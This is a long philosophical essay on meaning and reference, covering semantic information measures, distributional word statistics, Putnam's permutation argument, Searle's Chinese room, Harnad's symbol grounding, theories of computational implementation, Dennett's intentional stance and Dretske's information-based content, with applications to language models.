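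Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, complained that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that explicitly excluded it. They set out to measure a sentence's content, which is greater the more possibilities the sentence excludes. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible results. The content of "*a* is male and young, and *b* is female and young" is the 60 results it excludes, with 4 left open. This content is the complement of the set of worlds that Lewis's function gives for the sentence.

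To get an amount, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each case a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let *m*(*s*) be the total weight of the cases in which *s* is true. They then define two measures:

$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - m(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 m(s).$$

Take three independent facts: *p*, the shop is open; *q*, it is raining; and *r*, the bus is late. Suppose each of the eight possible cases has weight 1/8.

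| Sentence | True in | *m* | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* or not *p* | 8 cases | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *p* or *q* | 6 cases | 3/4 | 1/4 | about 0.42 |
| *p* | 4 cases | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *p* and *q* | 2 cases | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| *p* and *q* and *r* | 1 case | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 |
| *p* and not *p* | no cases | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each matches an intuition that the other violates. If you know that the shop is open and then learn that it is raining, you seem to gain as much from the second fact as from the first. The second measure matches this intuition, since each fact adds 1 bit. On the first measure, the rain adds only 1/4, because half of the cases it excludes were already excluded. But the second measure violates the intuition that two sentences together can't carry more information than the sum of what they carry separately. Suppose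 a lost key is in one of 64 drawers. One clue narrows the search to 32 drawers, and another to a different 32 that share only one drawer with the first. Each clue alone carries 1 bit, but together they carry 6 because they leave only one drawer.

The number of bits alone doesn't identify what a sentence means. "The shop is open" and "it is raining" both carry 1 bit. The sets of cases they exclude tell them apart, but to find those sets you must already know when each sentence is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel begin with a language whose predicates already designate properties, so a person has to supply what the predicates designate, as in Montague's theory.

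A person also has to choose the weights. Carnap and Bar-Hillel show that equal weights, though they look neutral, make it impossible to learn from experience. If all combinations of barking and silent dogs count equally, then after a thousand barking dogs the chance that the next one barks is still one half. More reasonable weights have to favour combinations in which the dogs resemble each other, and choosing them means taking a view on how evidence works.

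The measures also leave out the speaker and the listener. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compare their theory to the physics of ideal gases. Their "ideal" receiver has a perfect memory and sees every logical consequence at once, so "17 × 19 = 323" gives this receiver no information. They accept that the equation may tell an actual person quite a lot, but they assign that to psychology.

The last row of the table became known as the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. A contradiction excludes every case, so it has the maximum content and infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". They did not require information to be true, so a false sentence that excludes many cases was highly informative in their sense.

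The main response comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that information has to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, he measures how far a statement is from the situation it describes. Let Θ be 0 for a perfectly accurate statement, 1 for a tautology and −1 for a contradiction. A statement's informativeness is

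$$\iota = 1 - \Theta^2,$$

which gives 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for both tautologies and contradictions. False statements in between are harder to handle. If 200 people are coming to a party, it is false that 201 are coming and true that between 100 and 200 are, yet the caterer would rather have the false report. Floridi can say that the false report is informative without being information. Other philosophers measure how close a statement is to the whole truth and let false statements carry information as well.

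Floridi's proposal fits ordinary usage better, since few people would say that a contradiction had informed them of anything. But his measure also depends on what the situation is like, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel could calculate theirs from the language and the weights alone. If we read their measure only as the amount a sentence rules out, infinity is a reasonable value for a contradiction, which rules out everything.

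### Word statistics

Logicians had to specify what "dog" stands for. Some linguists instead tried to learn about a word from the text around it. Shannon had already shown that frequencies alone can produce text that resembles English. When he chose letters at random with equal probability, he got "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When he chose each letter based on the previous two, using probabilities taken from English, the output included "WHEY", "OF THE" and pronounceable non-words such as "GROCID". He then chose whole words according to how often each occurs in English.

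Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, credits the linguist Zellig Harris with the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Harris proposed it in 1954. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "lawyer" fits many of them badly. The hypothesis concerns which words can replace each other, and mathematicians have since developed this idea with category theory. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". He was interested in words that habitually occur together, such as "silly" and "ass", and he regarded this co-occurrence as one of several parts of a word's meaning.

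Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly two words keep company. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Suppose a program divides a text into 10,000 short windows. "Coffee" occurs in 100 of them, "cup" in 200, and both in 40. If the words were independent, they would share only 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2 windows. They share 20 times as many, so

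$$\text{PMI}(\text{coffee}, \text{cup}) = \log_2 \frac{0.004}{0.01 \times 0.02} = \log_2 20 \approx 4.3.$$

PMI is measured in Shannon's bits. By itself, "cup" has a probability of 0.02 and carries about 5.6 bits. In a window that contains "coffee", its probability rises to 0.4 and it carries only about 1.3 bits. The difference, about 4.3 bits, is the PMI of the two words, which measures how much less surprising one word makes the other.

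The measure is unreliable for rare words. If two words each occur only once in the text and happen to share a window, their PMI is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3. This single coincidence scores far higher than "coffee" and "cup", which share 40 windows. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, although they might occur together in a longer text. Practitioners usually ignore very rare words and replace negative scores with zero.

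We can also use Firth's kind of evidence to measure Harris's kind of similarity, by listing each word's PMI scores with many other words. For example, the scores with "cup", "drink" and "engine" might be (4.3, 3.0, 0) for "coffee", (4.0, 3.2, 0) for "tea" and (0, 0.5, 5.0) for "diesel". Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each context word. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is about 0.998 for "coffee" and "tea", and about 0.06 for "coffee" and "diesel". "Coffee" and "tea" can get similar vectors even if they never appear in the same window, because both appear near "cup" and "drink".

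Lists with tens of thousands of entries are unwieldy, so researchers compressed each one into a few hundred numbers, or trained neural networks to find short vectors directly. The best known of these methods is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. A year later, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of word2vec in effect compresses a table of PMI scores, with a constant subtracted from each score.

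With this method, nobody has to specify what "coffee" stands for. People still choose the text, decide what counts as a word and set the size of the windows, and other people wrote the text. But the program calculates the similarity of "coffee" and "tea" from the text, whereas in Montague's theory someone would have to write it in.

The program does not learn which things in the world are coffee. Replacing each word in the text with its own number would leave all the scores the same. The scores also do not show how two words are related. A high score for "coffee" and "cup" leaves open whether coffee goes in cups or cups are made of coffee, and "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors because people use them about the same things. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) call what such models acquire structural understanding, which is knowledge of how symbols combine and replace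 each other. They contrast it with other abilities that people also call understanding. Using "door" correctly in sentences is one ability, pointing to a door is another, and realising that a person with a heavy load who calls out "door!" wants it opened is a third. They argue that it is a mistake to treat these as a single ability that a system either has or lacks.

Simple co-occurrence counts do worst on words that Montague's method handles well, such as "every" and "no". These two words occur with many of the same nouns and verbs, so their vectors are similar, but "every dog barks" and "no dog barks" cannot both be true if there are any dogs. The counts also ignore word order, which affects meaning.

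Predicting the next word requires information about word order, but counting whole sequences soon becomes impossible as they get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, and almost all will never occur in any text. Models based on counts therefore usually used only the previous few words. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that learned word vectors and next-word probabilities together. Because similar words had similar vectors, learning from a sentence about a cat also changed the network's predictions for sentences about dogs. Such a model can also learn differences between "every" and "no" that a shared-window count misses. People write "no dog ever" much more often than "every dog ever", for the logical reason Ladusaw found, so a model must distinguish "no" from "every" to predict the next word well.

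## Why formal structure was said not to be enough: Putnam, Searle and Harnad

In a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell, the mathematician Max Newman gave a reason to doubt that a rich enough set of relations among words would settle which things the words stand for. The relations would settle this if only one way of matching words with things fit them all.

Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the physical world. They know that some relation among physical events has the same pattern as a relation among their perceptions, but they don't know what that physical relation is. Newman objected that this is hardly any knowledge. Suppose someone says that there are three things, and that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third. A spoon, a shoe and the Eiffel Tower fit this description, because in logic a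 relation is a set of ordered pairs, and (spoon, shoe) and (shoe, Eiffel Tower) make up such a set. Any other three things would fit too, so the description conveys only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter and wrote that he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed it himself.

Newman considered restricting the claim to "important" relations, which would exclude arbitrary sets of pairs. But importance would then have to be a basic feature of the world, which he thought was absurd.

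### Putnam's permutations

In "Models and Reality" (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that the truth of sentences does not determine what their words refer to. Suppose a world contains only Tom the cat, a mat and a cherry, and Tom is on the mat. Let π be a relabelling that sends Tom to the cherry, the mat to Tom and the cherry to the mat. Applying π to everything the words stand for gives a second interpretation of the same language.

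| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | {Tom} | {the cherry} |
| "mat" | {the mat} | {Tom} |
| "on" | {(Tom, the mat)} | {(the cherry, Tom)} |

"A cat is on a mat" is true on both interpretations. On the permuted interpretation, the cherry counts as a "cat", Tom counts as a "mat", and the pair (the cherry, Tom) belongs to "on". "A mat is on a cat" is false on both. "Something is neither a cat nor a mat" is true on both, but the cherry makes it true on the ordinary interpretation, while the mat makes it true on the permuted one.

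Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. For any objects *a* and *b*,

$$(\pi(a), \pi(b)) \in \text{on}^{*} \iff (a, b) \in \text{on},$$

where on\* is the permuted relation. In Tarski's terms, *a* satisfies a condition on the ordinary interpretation exactly when π(*a*) satisfies it on the permuted one. Words like "and", "not" and "every" preserve this match, so it holds for sentences of any length. Three objects allow 3! = 6 such interpretations, and a hundred objects allow about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷.

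The table covers only one state of the world, and someone might hope that the interpretations would come apart if Tom left the mat. Putnam showed that they need not. He kept "on" as it is and defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", case by case:

- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees.
- If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats.
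- If no cat is on any mat, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks.

No cherry is on a quark, so "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the possible worlds where a cat is on a mat. But in the actual world, which falls under the first case, "cat\*" applies to cherries. So even a complete version of Lewis's function from sentences to sets of worlds would leave open what the individual words refer to.

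Putnam rejected the reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat". He called it "just more theory", since a causal theory only adds more sentences whose words, including "cause", also need an interpretation. If "cause" stands for a suitably permuted relation between cherries and utterances, the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" stays true while "cat" refers to cherries.

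Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that this misunderstands the proposal. The causal theorist requires causation itself to connect cats with the use of "cat", rather than requiring a sentence about causation to be true. Whether that connection exists doesn't depend on what anyone's word "cause" refers to. Lewis seems right. A bridge stands because its steel is strong, and it would still stand if someone reinterpreted the engineer's sentence "the steel is strong".

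Lewis himself relied mainly on a different constraint, the naturalness of properties. A natural property marks a real resemblance among the things that have it, as being an electron does, whereas other properties pick out arbitrary collections. Lewis held that a correct interpretation must make people's beliefs and actions reasonable and assign properties that are as natural as possible. "Cat\*" does badly on this test because whether it applies to cherries or to cats depends on what is sitting on trees. The permuted "on" also does badly, since in the three-object world it relates the cherry to Tom, who may be in another room.

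Appealing to naturalness requires some relations to be important in the world itself, which Newman thought absurd. Naturalness also helps less with words whose meanings depend on people's interests, such as Chomsky's example of "tea", than with "electron" or "cat".

The permutation argument applies as much to people as to machines if structure alone gives a person's beliefs, memories and silent thoughts their content. Putnam used it against the view that truth is a match between words and a world that exists independently of any way of describing it, and did not conclude that people fail to refer to cats. Anyone who uses the argument against language models therefore has to say what people have in addition to structure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that people have intentions. But an intention to talk about cats has to be about cats, and something must explain that too. If the explanation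 is naturalness, it seems to favour the ordinary interpretation of a model's states as much as a person's.

### Searle in the room

Searle thought that people do have something more, and that no program could supply it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the claim, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because its programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

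Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and he identifies them all by shape alone. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands. In Chinese he has everything a program could give a computer, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

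As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs it, the core of the argument is short:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version. He argued that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, that minds have contents, or semantics, and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds. He used the Chinese room to support the claim about syntax. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But he thought that brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis, and that simulating the process would not produce intentionality, just as a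 simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he says, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This is the weakest of his answers. The philosopher David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, points out that people outside could ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, and they might express memories and opinions that conflict with the ones he gives in English. If anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of the language is poor evidence that nobody does. Searle objects that the reply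 assumes that the system understands. His objection is fair against anyone who offers the reply as proof, but a critic of premise 2 needs to show only that the system could understand.

The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera and moving limbs. Searle notes that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only processing symbols. Jerry Fodor answers that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of causal link between a symbol and the world, but this doesn't show that every kind is wrong. Putnam's elm example strengthens Fodor's point. If a word can refer to elms when its user can't recognise one, a symbol in the robot might refer to hamburgers even though the man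 inside doesn't know it does.

In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who understands the story. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

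Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out a strange consequence of this in 1980. Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the cells did. If Searle is right, she would keep speaking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by what she said. Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the intuition about the pipes. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves, but far too slowly for anyone to see light. It would be wrong to conclude that light isn't electromagnetic, and it may be just as wrong to trust our sense that slow plumbing could not understand.

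### Understanding with and without consciousness

Searle's thought experiment is about understanding, but he also draws a conclusion about meaning. He takes the attribution view, that the computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything" by themselves and any intentionality they seem to have is in the minds of programmers and users. The room alone does not establish this, because its Chinese characters have conventional meanings whether or not he knows them, as the word "bat" did in Sita's report. To show that a machine's states have no meaning of their own, Searle needs the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Many critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax, because its states cause each other and can be causally related to things in the world. In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are syntactic and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following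 a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that even computation exists only relative to an observer.

By 2010 Searle was describing the conclusion of his 1980 Chinese room argument in terms of consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the argument does not directly support that step. Daniel Dennett thinks Searle confused the claim that meaning cannot come from syntax with the claim that *awareness* of meaning cannot. Much of the argument's force does come from awareness, because readers imagine being Searle in the room, notice that nothing in his experience would feel like understanding Chinese, and conclude that there is no understanding.

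The encyclopedia's entry describes someone who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and replies "12", but who consciously experiences hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" It is natural to say that she understood the question she answered and that the experience was an anomaly. If so, experience does not determine *what* a person understands, though understanding anything might still require some consciousness.

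In *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding doesn't require consciousness. They distinguish structural meaning, the organised relations among concepts, from phenomenal access, the conscious experience of a meaning. In their view, a system understands if it responds to structural meaning, for example by translating an unpublished poem in the style of another poet. Consciousness changes what understanding is like for a subject but adds no meaning. They illustrate this with the mathematical concept of a group, which arose from the work of Évariste Galois. Once the concept was defined, it had consequences that nobody had thought of until later mathematicians discovered them.

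The example shows that structure can extend beyond what anyone is conscious of, but not that whatever contains the structure understands it, since a textbook on groups understands nothing. The argument therefore has to depend on responsiveness, and Searle would say that his room is responsive too.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi's answer to the Chinese room is less convincing. They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, because they take its rulebook to be a set of fixed rules with no model of how concepts relate, whereas a language model learns those relations from text. But Searle allowed the rulebook to be any program, and he stipulated that its answers match a native speaker's. It could list every number in a trained language model, with instructions for multiplying them. They accept that language models also ultimately manipulate symbols by formal rules.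 If the model understands when a computer runs it, they need to explain why nothing understands when Searle runs it by hand, and the obvious way to avoid that problem is to accept the systems reply.

They also argue from physics, claiming that word frequencies in texts by people and by models follow the same distribution as certain quantum particles. They admit that a program that pastes together old texts would also produce this distribution, but say that their thesis does not depend on this argument.

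The dispute is partly over the word "understanding". The two authors accept that one could reserve it for conscious beings, but think it better to widen the concept. They also disagree with Searle about what a program without consciousness can have. Searle holds that it understands nothing, while they hold that it can lack the experience of understanding and still have the rest. Behaviour is unlikely to settle this, because Searle granted in 1980 that a program's answers could be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. That is more than Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, when judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5, told to play a human character, for the human 73% of the time.

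### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, accepted that manipulating symbols is not enough and tried to work out what else is needed. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to other strings. This is hard but perhaps possible, because codebreakers do something similar using a first language and knowledge of the world, as Ventris did when he deciphered Linear B. Harnad then imagines learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language. He thinks this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces the same problem. A footnote adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

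His solution builds meaning up from the senses.

1. An iconic representation is an internal copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing copies, a system can tell how much two sights differ. It can't yet tell which are sights of horses, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into each other.
2. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything the system might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right names.
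3. A symbolic representation combines names that already have this connection. If "horse" and "stripes" have it, "zebra" can get it from the description "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

So most words need no sensory connection of their own. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, linking each word to the words it helps define, and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest.

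Harnad's proposal differs from the robot reply, which attaches a camera to a finished symbol system. In his model, sensory representations are part of the system and constrain how it uses its symbols. In a 1989 paper he argued that this protects the model from Searle's thought experiment, because the man in the room can do a computer's calculations without understanding Chinese, but he would have to see to do the work of an eye.

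Grounding also limits how far anyone can reassign what a system's words refer to, since a detector that responds to horses cannot be reinterpreted at will as a detector for cherries. But grounding does not fix reference completely, because a detector for water on Earth would respond in the same way to XYZ on Twin Earth. Harnad proposes to test whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Putnam would have failed this test for "elm", because he relied on experts to identify elms and Harnad's model includes only a single mind.

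Harnad admitted in 1990 that even a system that passed his test might lack subjective meaning. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was arguing that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. This brings him close to Searle's later position.

Language models have not changed Harnad's mind about grounding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he maintains that the program does not understand, because nothing directly connects its words to the things they refer to. He admits that he is surprised by how much it can do and says that nobody knows how it does it. He tentatively suggests that very large bodies of text have regularities of their own, which depend on the grounding of the people who wrote them. Harnad once questioned whether any system could pass even a written Turing test without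 drawing on sensory and motor abilities. Models trained largely on text have made that doubt much harder to maintain, so his case against them now rests on whether they understand their words rather than on how well they use them.

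## Whether meaning needs an observer

Searle's Chinese room argument assumed that there is a fact about which program a computer is running. Ten years later he withdrew that assumption. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) argues that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. A machine would then need an observer to have symbols at all, let alone meaningful ones. Other philosophers give the observer a smaller role. Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and meanings are real but visible only to someone who looks for them in a certain way. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan argued that causes and history can give a state its meaning without an observer.

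### Walls, rocks and programs

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s. A home computer contains no literal 0s and 1s. Engineers let one voltage count as 0 and another as 1, and they could have built the same computer from water pipes or, in an example Searle takes from Ned Block, from cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but its material must let it produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s.

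Searle concludes first that everything is a computer. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. His second conclusion, which he thinks goes deeper, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He argues that nobody could discover computation in the brain the way people discovered that the heart pumps blood, because an observer has to assign the computation.

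Putnam had already offered a proof of something close to the claim about the wall, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). A finite automaton is a list of states with rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Now watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its changing surroundings constantly affects it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let *s*₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range for the second minute, and so on. Then define two new states of the rock, using ∨ for "or":

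$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6.$$

If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. So if running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

One could object that *a* and *b* are artificial, as Lewis objected to unnatural interpretations of words. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude them. He objects instead that Putnam has matched only a single run. To implement an automaton, a system has to make the right transition from every state it could be in. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have entered a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover.

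Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument, and gets surprisingly far.

1. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever state it is put in). It then implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.
2. Automata with inputs can branch. But a system with the right outputs, a dial and a record of all its past inputs still implements every automaton that produces those outputs. A device that always prints 0 would thereby also implement one that laboriously tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 anyway.
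3. Chalmers therefore gives the automaton's states parts. Each part corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value depends on the values of the others. To fake this, every region would have to record the entire previous state. With three parts, the fake triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

No rock or wall could pass this last test. Chalmers admits that his definition still includes the impossibly large fakes and needs a further condition to exclude them.

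This refutes the claim about the wall, but Searle had said that he could do without it. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations among program states, could probably avoid making everything a computer. He also accepted that someone might find a pattern in his brain with the same structure as a text editor. He compared this to finding a rock shaped like a chair, since nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it as one. Chalmers says that a system implements a computation if it has the right causal pattern, while Searle also requires a user, so this part of their dispute is about how to use the word "computation".

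Searle's more substantial claim is that the pattern explains nothing. He compares the idea that the visual system computes distance with the idea that a nail computes how far to go into a board. But the cases differ, because if an engineer changes one number stored in a computer, she can use the program to predict what will happen next, no matter who wrote it. No part of the nail corresponds to a stored number that she could change.

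*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) settles for a weaker result than Putnam's. It argues that, over a limited time, any open system goes through the trace, or sequence of states, of an automaton executing a program. This matters if running a program is supposed to produce experience. Chalmers notes that Tim Maudlin raised a similar puzzle about how blocking an unused connection could change what anyone feels. But unused connections plausibly matter to meaning. When a child points at a dog and says "dog", what she means depends partly on what she would have said about a fox.

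### The mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies a form of Searle's argument to current AI. He argues that computation requires an experiencing agent, whom he calls a mapmaker. He accepts that a transistor can settle into a stable voltage by itself, but argues that only a mapmaker can treat that voltage as a member of a fixed set of symbols, a step he calls alphabetisation. He imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages are a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation cannot produce a conscious agent because it presupposes one.

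Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that he confuses naming a state with identifying it by what it does. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate depends on the device, so a claim about what will happen if someone raises the voltage can be wrong. Scientists must choose where a system ends and which variables to measure, but if they choose badly, their predictions fail. The melody example, like Putnam's rock, involves only a single run.

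Ma and Kanai are right about the melody, but their reply establishes only causal structure. One could describe completely which voltages open which gates without mentioning cats, and Newman's objection to Russell suggests that such a description wouldn't determine which states are about cats. Ma and Kanai don't claim that it would, and they leave open whether the vectors in artificial systems are grounded. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto describe this gap using the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between a signal, which is a physical event that triggers an effect, and a symbol, which designates something. On their view, no arrangement of signals, however complicated, amounts to a symbol, a claim that Dretske and Millikan reject.

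Lerchner concedes that a robot with sensors and motors would solve the part of Harnad's problem that concerns reference, though in his view it would still lack experience. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not show that a machine's states cannot be about anything.

In Searle's and Lerchner's arguments, the observer is whoever interprets the system, which for a language model means its engineers and users. The model outputs a series of numbers, and the engineers supply a table that pairs each number with a piece of text. If someone shuffled the table, readers would see gibberish, but the circuits would run as before. For Searle, a model running with no one to interpret it is just an electronic circuit. On Chalmers's account, the table is also a convention, but what the circuits compute is an objective fact that an analyst can get wrong.

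### Meaning seen from a stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing works as its maker intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Nobody can calculate what every transistor in a chess computer will do, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

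Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs in the fullest sense. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there predicts nothing we couldn't predict from its weight. People do. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics. A woman answers the phone, and a human who hears her side of the call predicts that her husband will bring his boss and a bottle of wine home for dinner. The Martians could reach the same prediction only by tracking an astronomical number of particles. They would be baffled that a human could make it from so little information, because they would have missed a real pattern in human behaviour.

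"Real Patterns" (1991) says what it takes for a pattern to be there. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found it. Dennett illustrates this with black and white bars printed with varying amounts of noise. Suppose a strip has 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, and a faulty printer flips each dot with probability *e*. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule, which is short, and then specify which dots break it. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about

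$$900 \times \left[-e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)\right] \text{ bits}.$$

At 1% noise this comes to about 73 bits, at 10% to 422 and at 25% to 730. At 50% it is 900, so the rule saves no bits and the bars are no longer a real pattern. In the same way, "he wants to catch the 8:15 train" is a short rule that accounts for much of what a man does in the morning, with some exceptions.

Critics say this makes meaning a matter of taste, since what a person believes would depend on who is describing him. Dennett did allow some choice. Two observers might use different rules to predict the same person, one set simpler and the other with fewer exceptions. If both predict about equally well, he thought, no deeper fact shows that only one of them has found the person's real beliefs. But observers can't choose what counts as success. Someone who insists that the man with the train to catch wants to stay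 in bed will predict his behavior wrongly.

Block's objection is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length. We could predict its replies very well using the intentional stance, yet Block thought it had no intelligence of its own. Dennett could reply that the table of replies would be too large to exist, so in practice only a system with a suitable internal organisation behaves this way. That reply gives a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of beliefs, but it weakens the claim that having beliefs consists only in being predictable from the intentional stance.

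The observer here is again an interpreter, but she is more like an analyst because her interpretations can fail. Suppose a user tells a language model that the keys are in the drawer and later asks where to look. Saying that the model believes the keys are in the drawer predicts its answer with far less computation than working through billions of multiplications. On Dennett's view, that is a reason to say that the model has the belief. A rival description, that the model continues the text as someone with that belief would, is nearly as short. The difference matters if the user asks for a story whose narrator thinks the keys are in the car. That belief seems to belong to the narrator, and an interpreter who attributes it to the model will predict badly once the story ends.

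### Causes and functions

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske started from Shannon's theory and added a condition to get content out of it. Leaving aside what a receiver already knows, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r) = 1, \qquad \text{while } P(s \text{ is } F) < 1.$$

If a fuel gauge reads half full only when the tank is half full, that reading carries the information that the tank is half full, whether or not the driver looks at it.

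Dretske's formula requires a probability of 1, however, so a signal can never carry false information, and the formula captures only what Grice called natural meaning. Suppose something in a child's brain fires at horses and also, on dark nights, at cows. When a cow sets it off, we want to say that the child has mistaken a cow for a horse. But by Dretske's formula the state doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. At best it carries the information that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, which is true, and any other error can be redescribed as a correct report in the same way.

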